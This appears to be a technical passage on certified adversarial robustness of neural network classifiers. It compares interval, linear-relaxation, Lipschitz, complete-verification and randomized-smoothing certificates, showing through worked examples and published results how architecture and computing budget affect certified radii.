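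With GloRo or LipNeXt, examining fixed weights does not show the bound's full effect, because the bound already shaped those weights during training. Ordinary accuracy helps show this effect, since it can be measured without a certificate. In the 2023 comparison, the three architectures differ by more than seven points in certified accuracy, but each certifies between 81% and 83% of the images it classifies correctly, at every depth that converged. In LipNeXt's width series, the share stays between 56% and 58%. The networks with higher certified accuracy have it mostly because they classify more images correctly. For the ConvNet and the ResNet, loose bounds probably forced training to restrict the weights more severely, which lowered their accuracy. A better certificate applied after training would not restore that accuracy.

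The deeper ConvNet's lower certified accuracy doesn't establish that it is less robust. With 12 blocks, its robust accuracy is between 59.2%, its certified accuracy, and 72.5%, its ordinary accuracy. The 6-block version has a robust accuracy of at least 64.0%. An attack that reduced the deeper network's accuracy below 64.0% would prove that the extra blocks had made it less robust, while a better certificate that raised its certified accuracy above 64.0% would show that at least part of the gap came from the bound.

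## A worked example: one function written as two networks

Two trained networks of different depth compute different functions, so a gap between their certified radii may partly reflect a difference in true robustness. If we instead write a single function as two networks, their true radii are equal at every input, and any difference in certified radius comes from the certificate.

### The two networks

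The plain network has two inputs, no hidden layer and the margin

1 + x₁

At the origin the margin is 1. It reaches zero on the line x₁ = −1, so the true radius is 1 in both the l2 and the l-infinity distance. IBP, Fast-Lin and the product of layer norms all certify exactly 1, since there is only one linear layer to bound.

The rotated network adds a hidden layer that has no effect on the function. It turns the input by 45 degrees, splits each coordinate into a positive and a negative part, puts the parts back together and undoes the turn. The turned coordinates are

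a = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and b = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

and the four hidden neurons compute ReLU(a), ReLU(b), ReLU(−a) and ReLU(−b). Since ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) = y for every y, the margin is

1 + [ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b)]/√2 = 1 + (a + b)/√2 = 1 + x₁

In matrix form, with R for the rotation, the hidden layer and the weights after it compute Rᵀ(ReLU(Rx) − ReLU(−Rx)), which is just x.

### Three certificates at the origin

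**IBP.** Over an l-infinity ball of radius ε, a and b each range from −√2ε to √2ε, so every hidden output ranges from 0 to √2ε. IBP computes the lowest margin by setting ReLU(−a) and ReLU(−b) to √2ε and the other two outputs to zero. This gives a margin of 1 − 2ε and a certified radius of ½. No input produces this combination, because a is lowest at the corner (−ε, ε) and b is lowest at (−ε, −ε).

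**Fast-Lin.** All four neurons are unstable, with l = −√2ε and u = √2ε, so every line has slope ½. The sloped parts again add up to 1 + x₁, which is at least 1 − ε in the ball. The two neurons with negative output weights each lower the bound by another ε/2, which makes it 1 − 2ε. The certified radius is again ½.

**Norm product.** In the l2 norm, the first layer stacks R on top of −R and stretches every vector by √2. The four output weights are all ±1/√2, so their norm is √2 as well. The product is 2 and the certified radius ½. (In l-infinity the two norms are √2 and 2√2, which gives only ¼.)

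The three certificates reach ½ for different reasons, as one can see by leaving out the rotation and keeping only the split into positive and negative parts:

| Network | IBP, l-infinity | Fast-Lin, l-infinity | Norm product, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Identity layer without rotation | 1 | 2/3 | ½ |
| Identity layer with rotation | ½ | ½ | ½ |

IBP is exact on the split, because the interval it computes for ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) is the interval for y, so all of its looseness comes from the rotation. The rotation has norm 1 and leaves the norm product unchanged, but the split doubles the product. The split and the rotation both loosen the Fast-Lin bound.

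CROWN does worse than Fast-Lin on the rotated network. Its rule sets the lower slope to 1 when u = |l|, and the certified radius falls to 2/5. Lower slopes of 0 would give a radius of 2/3, the best that α-CROWN could reach by tuning the slopes.

Someone who saw only the certified radii would conclude that the extra layer halved the network's robustness. They would also rank the rotated network below a plain one with margin 0.6 + x₁, whose true radius at the origin is only 0.6.

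### The same weights at another input

We now change the constant so that the margin is x₁ − 9, and certify both networks at (10, 0). All the weights stay the same. The margin there is 1 and the true radius is still 1.

At this point a and b are both about 7.07. Neither can change sign until ε reaches 5, so two hidden neurons are always on and two are always off. Fast-Lin therefore needs no relaxation and certifies the full radius of 1. IBP still gives ½, because the rotation widens the intervals just as much when every neuron is stable. The norm product also gives ½, because it depends only on the weights and the margin.

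Between the two inputs, Fast-Lin's radius changes smoothly. Take the margin x₁ − t + 1 at the point (t, 0), which is always at distance 1 from the boundary. For t between 0 and 2, Fast-Lin certifies

(1 + √(1 + 2t²))/4

This is 0.5 at t = 0, about 0.68 at t = 1, and 1 for all t ≥ 2. So even a single extra layer has no fixed Fast-Lin penalty, because the penalty depends on how close the test inputs are to the points where the neurons switch.

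### More layers and more inputs

A deeper version has three hidden layers. The first and third use the rotated coordinates and the second uses the original ones, each with the same split into positive and negative parts. The network still computes 1 + x₁, but the certified radii at the origin are now ¼ for IBP, 2/11 for Fast-Lin and ⅛ for the l2 norm product. With five hidden layers alternating in the same way, IBP gives ⅛ and the norm product 1/32. The true radius remains 1, so adding layers can make the approximation ratio arbitrarily large.

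In higher dimensions a single rotation is enough to do great damage. In their work on interval bounds, Mao and colleagues calculated how much IBP's box grows on average when a linear network multiplies the input by a random orthogonal matrix and then by its transpose. With d inputs and no compression in between, their formula becomes

1 + 2(d − 1)/π

The real box does not grow. For d = 2 the factor is about 1.6, somewhat below the factor of 2 for the 45-degree rotation, the worst case in two dimensions. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image it is about 500.

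Published proofs use identity layers in a similar way. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, study relaxations that are much tighter than Fast-Lin because they bound several neurons and several consecutive layers jointly. They insert identity layers between the two halves of a network until no group of layers treated jointly can span both halves. The function stays the same, but the relaxation can no longer relate values in one half to values in the other. For any relaxation that covers a fixed fraction of the layers at a time, but not all of them, they can build a network that makes its error arbitrarily large.

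### Extra width that cancels

Extra width can do the same. If we add two identical neurons to the rotated network's hidden layer, each computing ReLU(x₁ + k) for some constant k, and give them output weights of +c and −c, their contributions cancel at every input, so the function does not change.

The constant k decides whether the new neurons are on, off or unstable around the origin. With c = 2, the certified radii are:

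| Added pair | IBP, l-infinity | Fast-Lin, l-infinity | Norm product, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always off (k = −10) | ½ | ½ | 0.16 |
| Always on (k = 10) | 1/6 | ½ | 0.16 |
| Unstable (k = 0) | ¼ | ⅓ | 0.16 |

IBP bounds the two copies as if they could take different values, so it subtracts c times the length of their output interval. That interval is longest when the neurons are always on. An unstable neuron's outputs stop at zero, which makes its interval half as long here, and the interval of a neuron that is always off has length zero. Fast-Lin cancels the pair exactly unless the neurons are unstable. Then it bounds one copy by the lower line and the other by the upper line, and subtracts c times the distance between the lines.

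The norm-product radius shrinks in all three cases, even when the new neurons are inactive everywhere near the input. When k = 0, the radii are 1/(2 + c) for IBP, 2/(4 + c) for Fast-Lin and 1/(2√(2 + 2c²)) for the norm product. All three tend to zero as c grows.

### What depends on the function and what depends on how it is written

IBP, Fast-Lin, CROWN and the norm product are therefore not properties of the function a network computes. They also depend on how the network writes it. Two other kinds of certificate give the plain and the rotated network the same radius:

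- A complete verifier finds 1 for both, if it has enough time. The lines a = 0 and b = 0 cut the ball into four pieces. Within each piece no neuron switches, so the margin is visibly 1 + x₁.
- Randomized smoothing, if one knows the exact vote probabilities, uses nothing but the network's answers on noisy inputs, and the two networks give the same answers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that for a two-class linear classifier the smoothed radius equals the true distance to the boundary, which is 1 here. For a neural network nobody can compute the probabilities exactly, so in practice one estimates them from samples.

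A certificate that depends only on the function can still be loose. For example, the margin divided by the exact Lipschitz constant can be much smaller than the true radius.

A certificate can depend on the weights and still be correct. The rotated network does keep its answer within a radius of ½. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) separates weight dependence from unsoundness in a certificate based on the curvature of the loss. Adding the same vector to every class's last-layer weights changes every class's score by the same amount, so predictions stay the same, but it can make the curvature bound behind the certificate arbitrarily large. Even two standard conventions for writing the same last layer, centring the class weights or fixing one class's weights at zero, give bounds that differ by a factor of two on average. Separately, the certificate was unsound because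 its derivation had dropped a term.

Different rewritings affect different certificates. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and constant by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function and the IBP and Fast-Lin radii unchanged. But doing this to one of the rotated network's four neurons cuts the l2 norm-product radius from 0.5 to 0.08. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) considers bounds on how far the output moves when the weights change, and shows that such rescaling can make the usual bounds arbitrarily pessimistic.

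One remedy is to rewrite each network in a form that suits the certificate before comparing them. This works for Opazo's last layer, where centring the weights gives the smallest bound of any equivalent choice, but it is much harder for whole networks. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, note that ReLU(x) and x + ReLU(−x) are the same function, but a relaxation whose lower line always has slope 0 bounds them differently. For x between −1 and 1, it gives a lower bound of 0 for the first expression and −1 for the second. Always using slope 1 swaps the two results, so the better way to write the function depends on the certificate.

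They also prove that for some functions, no finite ReLU network has exact bounds on every box of inputs under a relaxation that treats neurons one at a time. One such function is the larger of two numbers, max(x, y), which can be written as y + ReLU(x − y). When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, even the tightest relaxation of this kind gives an upper bound of 1.5, although max(x, y) never exceeds 1. Every other finite ReLU network for this function also has inexact bounds on some box of inputs. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent one on which the strongest relaxation that treats a whole layer jointly is exact. However, their construction appends a piece that clips the output to its true range, so building it requires already knowing that range.

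### How far the example reaches

Nobody trains networks like these. Nothing in training favours a rotation that the next layer exactly undoes, and weight decay works against cancelling pairs, since shrinking their output weights lowers the penalty without changing the function. A verifier could also merge exact duplicates before it starts. The example proves that architecture can change a certified radius by any factor while robustness stays fixed, but it doesn't show how large the factor usually is. Opazo makes the same distinction: one counterexample is enough to show that a score is not a property of the function, but only measurements can show how often large distortions arise in ordinary training.

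Trained networks do contain partial cancellation, and it can be far more severe than in the example. The rotated network has a propagation tightness of ½ at the point (10, 0), compared with 0.001 for the CIFAR-10 network that Mao and colleagues trained adversarially at 2/255.

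## Whether tighter and exact verifiers remove the dependence on architecture

In the worked example, fast certificates gave the plain and rotated networks different radii although both compute the same function. Tighter relaxations reduce this error, but the remaining error still depends on architecture and training. A complete verifier avoids the error if it finishes, but its running time varies widely between networks. Under a time limit, it therefore leaves more queries unresolved on some architectures than on others.

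### The convex relaxation barrier

Fast-Lin and CROWN enclose an unstable neuron between one upper and one lower line. For a neuron with input y between l and u and output z, the smallest convex region around the ReLU's graph is a triangle:

z ≥ 0

z ≥ y

z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

The first two inequalities are the lower lines with slopes 0 and 1, and the last is Fast-Lin's upper line. CROWN has to choose one of the lower lines, while the triangle includes both. Finding the lowest margin that the triangles allow is then a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. Standard software solves such problems exactly in polynomial time, though much more slowly than Fast-Lin evaluates its formula.

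In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues showed that no method that relaxes each ReLU separately can give a tighter bound than this linear program, provided the program uses the best l and u that such relaxations can supply. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It also applies to verifiers that work on the dual problem, a reformulation in which every trial solution gives a valid bound, even when they start from the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem.

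The rotated network is a small example of the barrier. Its true radius at the origin is 1, but the triangle relaxation certifies only 2/3, the same as CROWN with the best possible slopes.

To find out how much the barrier matters in trained networks, Salman and colleagues solved separate linear programs for the bounds l and u of every hidden neuron and then for the final margin. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time, spread over a cluster of 1,000 machines. Because the method needs so much computation, they computed certified radii for only ten images from each dataset.

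The optimum was only slightly better than a fast relaxation that sets its lines by a fixed rule. On MNIST, the attack radius was still 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks without certified training. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified radius for all the models, so if one model's certified radius were twice another's, that would usually be enough to show that it is more robust.

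### Relaxing neurons jointly

The triangle method loses information because it treats neurons in the same layer as independent. In the rotated network, one hidden neuron computes ReLU(a) and another computes ReLU(−a). When a is 0, both outputs are 0, but each triangle allows any value from 0 to about 0.7ε. The linear program can therefore set one output to 0 and the other to about 0.7ε, although no real input with a = 0 produces those outputs.

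A multi-neuron relaxation encloses the possible outputs of several neurons in one convex region. For this pair, the actual outputs always satisfy ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a. A linear equation that holds throughout a set also holds throughout the smallest convex region around it, so the joint relaxation preserves the equation. Applying the relaxation to both pairs recovers the exact margin, 1 + x₁, and certifies the full radius of 1.

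*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) presents a relaxation that gets past the barrier while still treating one neuron at a time. It relates a neuron's output to each of the neuron's inputs separately, whereas the triangle relaxation relates the output only to the weighted sum of those inputs.

If a neuron adds ten inputs, each between −1 and 1, and five of them are 1 and five are −1, the sum and the output are both 0. The triangle relaxation allows an output of up to 5 there, because the sum could range from −10 to 10. The new relaxation allows only 0, because it is exact when every input is at an end of its range. The new relaxation also certifies the full radius of 1 for the rotated network.

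Describing this tighter region can take many inequalities, up to 1,260 for a neuron with ten inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues avoid listing them all with a fast procedure that finds the inequality a trial solution violates most. Even the quicker of their two algorithms verified more images than the best possible triangle method. In several cases, their methods also verified more images than kPoly, a multi-neuron verifier.

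These relaxations still depend on architecture. The one by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues is the tightest possible if a neuron's inputs can take every combination of values in a box. This is true of pixels but usually not of a hidden layer's outputs, so deeper layers still introduce error. For multi-neuron relaxations, the theorem by Mao, Zhang and Vechev in the worked example shows that inserted identity layers can make the error arbitrarily large unless the relaxation covers all the layers at once.

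### Mixed-integer programming and branch and bound

A complete verifier has to consider whether each unstable neuron is on or off. Mixed-integer programming does this by giving each unstable neuron a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and by replacing the triangle's upper side with two constraints:

z ≤ uδ

z ≤ y − l(1 − δ)

Together with z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y, these constraints force z to equal y when δ is 1 and to equal 0 when δ is 0, so the problem now describes the network exactly. If δ could take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints would describe the triangle again, so the relaxed and exact answers differ only because the exact problem requires δ to be 0 or 1.

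Solvers usually do this by branch and bound. The verifier first bounds the margin over the whole ball with a relaxation, and if the bound is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise it picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into one part with y ≥ 0 and another with y ≤ 0. The neuron is linear in each part, and the extra condition can also narrow the intervals of other neurons. The verifier repeats this process on each part until it has proved a positive margin in all of them or found an adversarial example.

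*Learning to Split* (2025) notes that a network with N ReLU neurons has up to 2^N activation patterns. But a good verifier checks very few of them, because once it finds a positive bound on one part, it doesn't need to split that part further. Its speed depends on how tight its bounds are and which neurons it splits first.

### How architecture comes back through the time limit

With unlimited time and exact arithmetic, a complete verifier's answer depends only on the function, but the time it needs also depends on how the network computes that function. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, point out that a network with 1,000 ReLU neurons, of which 100 are unstable, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 neurons that are all unstable, so they train networks to have fewer unstable neurons.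 According to Salman and colleagues, this makes verification faster but somewhat reduces the network's performance.

Near the true radius, a verifier using the triangle relaxation can certify the plain network from the worked example without splitting the ball, but it has to split the ball into four parts for the rotated network. A similar identity layer for a 784-pixel image could require up to 2^784 parts. A verifier with a one-hour limit might therefore certify the plain network and leave the rotated one undecided.

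Verification researchers use this effect to make test problems harder. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of problems made with ReluSplitter, a program that makes a network's stable neurons unstable to produce an equivalent network that is harder to verify. The competition gives verifiers three times as long on the rewritten networks as on the originals.

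### Three MNIST networks at a radius of 0.1

Salman and colleagues also ran the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, with a time limit of 3,600 seconds, and compared it with the relaxations on the MNIST test set. They report robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. Three of their networks can be compared at an l-infinity radius of 0.1. Two have two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and were trained differently. The third has one hidden layer of 500 neurons.

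| Network | Ordinary error | Attack | Complete verifier | Best triangle method | Cheap relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, certified training | 4.09% | at least 13.39% | exactly 14.45% | at most 17.24% | at most 18.32% |
| Two hidden layers, adversarial training | 3.33% | at least 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | at most 61.59% | at most 71.34% |
| One hidden layer, adversarial training | 4.18% | at least 11.51% | 14.36% to 30.81% | at most 60.14% | at most 67.50% |

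Of the two networks with two hidden layers, the certified-training network is provably more robust, because its error of 14.45% is below the adversarially trained network's lowest possible error of 16.25%. The true difference is between 2 and 20 points. The fast relaxation puts the networks in the right order but 53 points apart, and solving the triangle method to its optimum only reduces that gap to 44 points. Even this optimum is at least 27 points above the true error for the adversarially trained network, compared with less than 3 points for the certified-training network.

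The two networks can be ranked without exactly verifying the adversarially trained one, which is harder to verify. An ordinary attack shows that its error is at least 15.86%, while the complete verifier gives 14.45% for the other network, on which it runs quickly. The two relaxations are too loose to prove this order, because their bounds for the other network, 17.24% and 18.32%, both exceed 15.86%.

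The two adversarially trained networks are harder to rank. The attack, the exact verifier and both relaxations all give better results for the network with one hidden layer, but they don't prove that its error is lower. By the exact verifier's figures, its error could be anywhere from 20 points lower than the other network's to 14.6 points higher.

Agreement between the methods is limited evidence, because each gives only a one-sided bound and the size of its error may depend on the architecture. Under the attack, the one-layer network led by 4.4 points. The complete verifier then found adversarial examples that the attack had missed for another 2.9% of the images on that network and 0.4% on the two-layer one, which cut the lead to 1.9 points. More than half of the apparent lead therefore came from adversarial examples the attack had missed. Even a proven ranking would not isolate the effect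 of depth, because the networks also differ in width.

The verifier left slightly fewer images undecided on the one-layer network, 16.5% against 18.1%, although it has two and a half times as many hidden neurons. Training has a much larger effect. For a network of the two-layer design with ordinary training, the undecided share was 3% at a radius of 0.02, 28% at 0.03 and 41% at 0.05. With certified training, the verifier settled every image at radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. (Salman and colleagues trained a separate network for each of these four radii, and the one for 0.4 misclassifies 68% of unaltered images.)

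### What the hardness theorem means for networks of different sizes

For the l1 distance, a better fast certificate cannot make complete verification unnecessary in the worst case unless P = NP. Weng and colleagues proved that, if P ≠ NP, no fast certificate can guarantee an approximation ratio better than about ln n for every network with n neurons.

If a stronger assumption called the exponential time hypothesis is true, somewhat more than polynomial time is not enough either. The hypothesis is that 3SAT, a standard hard problem about logical formulas, takes at least exponential time to solve. Weng and colleagues showed that any method with such a guarantee would then need time that grows at least roughly like 2^(n^c), for some fixed c between 0 and 1.

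The limit, ln n, rises slowly with the number of neurons n. It is about 8.5 for the small MNIST network of Tjeng and colleagues, which has 4,804 neurons, and about 10.8 for their large one, which has 48,064. These values don't estimate how loose a certificate is on either network, so their ratio can't be used to correct a comparison between the two. Adding 10,000 neurons that never switch on, for example, raises ln n but leaves Fast-Lin's radius unchanged.

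Ranking networks correctly by true radius is as hard as computing that radius. If a polynomial-time method could always determine which of two networks has the larger true radius, one could find any network's radius by binary search over r, comparing it with simple networks whose margin is r + x₁ and whose true radius at the origin is exactly r. Since computing the exact radius is NP-hard, no polynomial-time method can rank every pair correctly unless P = NP. The same argument applies to the l-infinity distance.

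The difficulty remains even if a method only has to order radii that are far apart. If a method were always right about radii that differ by more than a factor k, the same search would give a certificate with a ratio of at most about k². For l1, the theorem implies that k must be at least about √(ln n), or 3 for 10,000 neurons. Fast certificates can still correctly rank most networks that people train, but no proof can guarantee this for all networks.

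### What current verifiers can settle

VNN-COMP, the annual competition that uses ReluSplitter, runs verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. In the main track of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN with branch and bound, settled 2,575 problems, NeuralSAT settled 2,437 and PyRAT settled 2,092. PyRAT was entered in 15 of the track's 16 sets of problems, and the other two were entered in all 16. The best verifiers increasingly work in the same way, computing linear bounds on graphics processors and splitting the cases that remain.

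In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that α,β-CROWN won again. Second place went to vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fell to fourth.

Network size in the competition varies with network type. The 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks have 300 neurons each. In early work, verifying one property of these networks took from seconds to days, and the 2026 time limit was 116 seconds. The residual networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The competition also includes VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow changes to only one pixel. The two vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters because the α,β-CROWN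 team made them shallow and narrow to keep verification feasible.

The share of problems solved in the competition does not measure certified accuracy. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that CROWN alone could certify, and for the transformers it also removed images on which an attack succeeded. The remaining problems are useful for comparing verifiers but not for comparing the networks' robustness.

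Even a complete verifier's answer can depend on more than the mathematical function, because real networks run with rounded numbers. At the 2025 competition, some adversarial examples changed the prediction on one type of hardware but not on another. With no tolerance for rounding, the judges counted five results from NeuralSAT and two from CORA, another verifier, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. With a tolerance of one millionth, the counts rose to 17 and 20. α,β-CROWN had no such results under either rule. In 2026 the organisers fixed the software used to check counterexamples and stopped accepting inputs even slightly outside the permitted region.

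For comparing architectures, the most useful figures in Ladner and colleagues' report come from a new set of problems by Konstantin Kaulen. He trained a standard and a wide CNN7 for each of three settings, aiming for the best available certified classifiers. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Adding the timeouts to the certified accuracy gives the highest robust accuracy each network could have:

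| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Timed out | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% to 35.92% |
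| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81% to 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35% to 32.36% |

The two ranges overlap in all three settings, so we can't tell which network is more robust. The uncertainty is small at 8/255, where the verifier timed out about equally often on both networks and the wide one could be ahead by at most 0.43 points.

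At 2/255, the wide network is almost six points behind in certified accuracy but has more than twice as many timeouts. If the same share of timed-out images is robust for both networks, the wide network is ahead when that share exceeds 74%. More computing time could show which network is more robust, but the wide network's timeouts alone have already used almost 400 hours. Trying a stronger attack on the timed-out images first would take less computing time, and every adversarial example it found would lower the upper bound on a network's robust accuracy.

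## Randomized smoothing: a radius computed without the weights

Randomized smoothing computes a certified radius from a network's predictions alone. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an input, takes a majority vote and converts the size of the majority into a distance. Width, depth and unstable neurons therefore cannot loosen the bound as they loosen interval bounds or linear relaxations, but they still affect the radius by changing the votes. The person running the test chooses the amount of noise and the number of copies, which also affect the radius.

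### From votes to a radius

The method starts from an ordinary classifier f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give after normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ changes every input value. Cohen and colleagues estimate these probabilities by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most common answer, A.
2. Run f on n fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for A.
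3. Compute from the count a lower confidence bound p on the probability that f answers A. The chance that p is too high is at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If p is above ½, return A and the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a bound of p = 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64 and p = 0.99 gives 1.16.

The formula comes from a worst case. Moving the input by a distance D moves every noisy copy by D, and A may lose votes. Cohen and colleagues proved that A loses the most when f's decision boundary is a plane perpendicular to the move. A's share of the vote is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ), which stays above ½ as long as D is below σΦ⁻¹(p).

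The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier g, not the base classifier f, which may have adversarial examples much closer to the input. An attack on f that doesn't change the outcome of the vote therefore doesn't refute the certificate, and its radius can't be used in the ordering rule for smoothed classifiers. The failure probability applies to each input separately, so among 10,000 certified images, up to ten radii could be wrong on average.

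### What still differs between models

Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about f. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the black-box property and writes the certificate as a function of p alone. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) points out that g depends on f only through how f divides the input space among the classes. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) analyses how the radius grows with the number of samples. This analysis needs only the vote counts, so it also covers models that process both images and text.

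Two models can still get different radii because one classifies noisy images more accurately. Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise. Its accuracy was at least 78% on every class without noise, but at σ = 0.25 it fell to zero on at least three quarters of the classes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) also finds that certified accuracy drops sharply without noise in training. Smoothing is therefore a poor way to test a defence built for another certificate, because a network trained with IBP could be very robust on clean images and still get a smoothed radius of zero.

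The choice of σ matters as well. The formula multiplies by σ, but more noise makes images harder to recognise. Mohapatra and colleagues trained and smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers at several noise levels:

| σ | Mean radius, all images | Mean radius, correct images only | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 55.4% | 89.2% |
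| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 20.8% | 72.8% |
| 3.00 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 1.2% | 41.0% |

As σ grows, the mean certified radius over correctly classified images keeps rising while the classifier becomes nearly useless. Accuracy falls unevenly across classes because smoothing shrinks some decision regions, particularly those surrounded by other classes, and a larger σ shrinks them further.

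The shape of the regions also determines how loose the formula is. Suppose two classifiers with 784 inputs and two classes each answer A on 90% of the noisy copies of an image. In the first, class A is everything on one side of a plane, and in the second it is a ball centred on the image. Both get a certified radius of 1.28σ. This is exact for the plane, but with the ball the vote does not change until the image has moved by about 7.2σ. Nearly all of the noise is in directions other than the direction of the move, so a small move barely changes how far the noisy copies are from the centre of the ball.

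The approximation ratio is thus 1 for one classifier and 5.6 for the other. Real decision regions are neither half-spaces nor balls, but if their shape tends to vary with a network's width or depth, the looseness of the smoothed radius will vary too, even though the formula doesn't use the weights.

### The sampling cap

The best possible result is that all n copies vote for A. The lower confidence bound is then α^(1/n), which is slightly below 1, so the radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). With α = 0.001 the limits are:

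| Samples | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

A classifier that always gives the same answer has an infinite true radius, but randomized smoothing with 100,000 samples certifies a radius of only 3.81σ for it. At σ = 0.25 that is 0.95, so every model has a certified accuracy of zero at a radius of 1, however robust it is.

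The cap lowers the average certified radius more for more robust models. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021), Horváth, Müller and colleagues certified two versions of ResNet-110, a 110-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. One had Gaussian training, which adds noise to the training images. The other had Consistency training, which also penalises predictions that vary between noisy copies of an image. Going from 100,000 to a million samples raised the average certified radius from 0.535 to 0.552 for the first and from 0.708 to 0.752 for the second. For the second network, certified accuracy rose from zero to 14.6% at a radius of 2 but did not change at radii up to 0.75. The lead of Consistency training in average radius grew from 0.173 to 0.200, although neither network's weights had changed.

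### Two ResNets under the same procedure

Horváth and colleagues also ran the procedure on ResNet-20, which has 20 layers and less than a sixth of ResNet-110's parameters. With 100,000 samples, the average certified radii were:

| σ | Training | ResNet-20 | ResNet-110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 0.434 | 0.450 |
| 0.25 | Consistency | 0.528 | 0.546 |
| 0.50 | Gaussian | 0.534 | 0.535 |
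| 0.50 | Consistency | 0.691 | 0.708 |
| 1.00 | Gaussian | 0.538 | 0.532 |
| 1.00 | Consistency | 0.757 | 0.778 |

Consistency training beats Gaussian training on both networks at every noise level, by 21% to 46%. The deeper network is never more than 4% ahead of the shallower one, and in one row it is behind. By contrast, Fast-Lin's certified radii for MNIST networks fell steeply with depth.

The differences in the table are small and uncertain. Retraining ResNet-20 with different random seeds at σ = 0.25 gave a standard deviation of about 0.005. Each figure was measured on 500 test images, using the best of 10 or 50 trained networks, chosen on separate images. The order can also change with the radius. With Gaussian training at σ = 0.25, ResNet-20 leads 63.4% to 60.0% at a radius of 0.25 but trails 26.6% to 30.6% at 0.75. Both networks are residual designs, so the comparison may not apply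 to architectures that differ more.

Averaging several small networks helped more than depth. Five ResNet-20s with Gaussian training together have 79% of the parameters of one ResNet-110, but at σ = 0.25 their averaged outputs reached 0.500, compared with 0.450 for the ResNet-110. Each network's response to noise is partly random, and averaging cancels some of that randomness, so the votes become more consistent and p rises.

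Depth also affects computing time. Certifying 500 images took 4.12 hours with ResNet-110 and 0.825 hours with ResNet-20 on the same type of graphics card, so ResNet-20 could classify five times as many noisy copies in the same time. Under Consistency training at σ = 0.5, ten times as many samples raised ResNet-110's radius by 0.044, so five times as many would probably raise ResNet-20's from 0.691 to above 0.708. When computing time is fixed, architecture matters again, as it does with complete verifiers.

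*Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024) saves time by training a substitute network to predict the vote counts of the classifier being certified. The ResNet-20, ResNet-56 and ResNet-110 listed in its results are the substitutes, not the certified classifiers. Because their predictions can be too high, the resulting radii are estimated, not proven.

### What the average certified radius rewards

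Most of the figures above are average certified radii, a measure that Sun and colleagues want researchers to stop using to evaluate randomized smoothing. They surveyed papers from leading conferences and found seven that claimed the best results based on this average, although certified accuracy had not improved at every radius.

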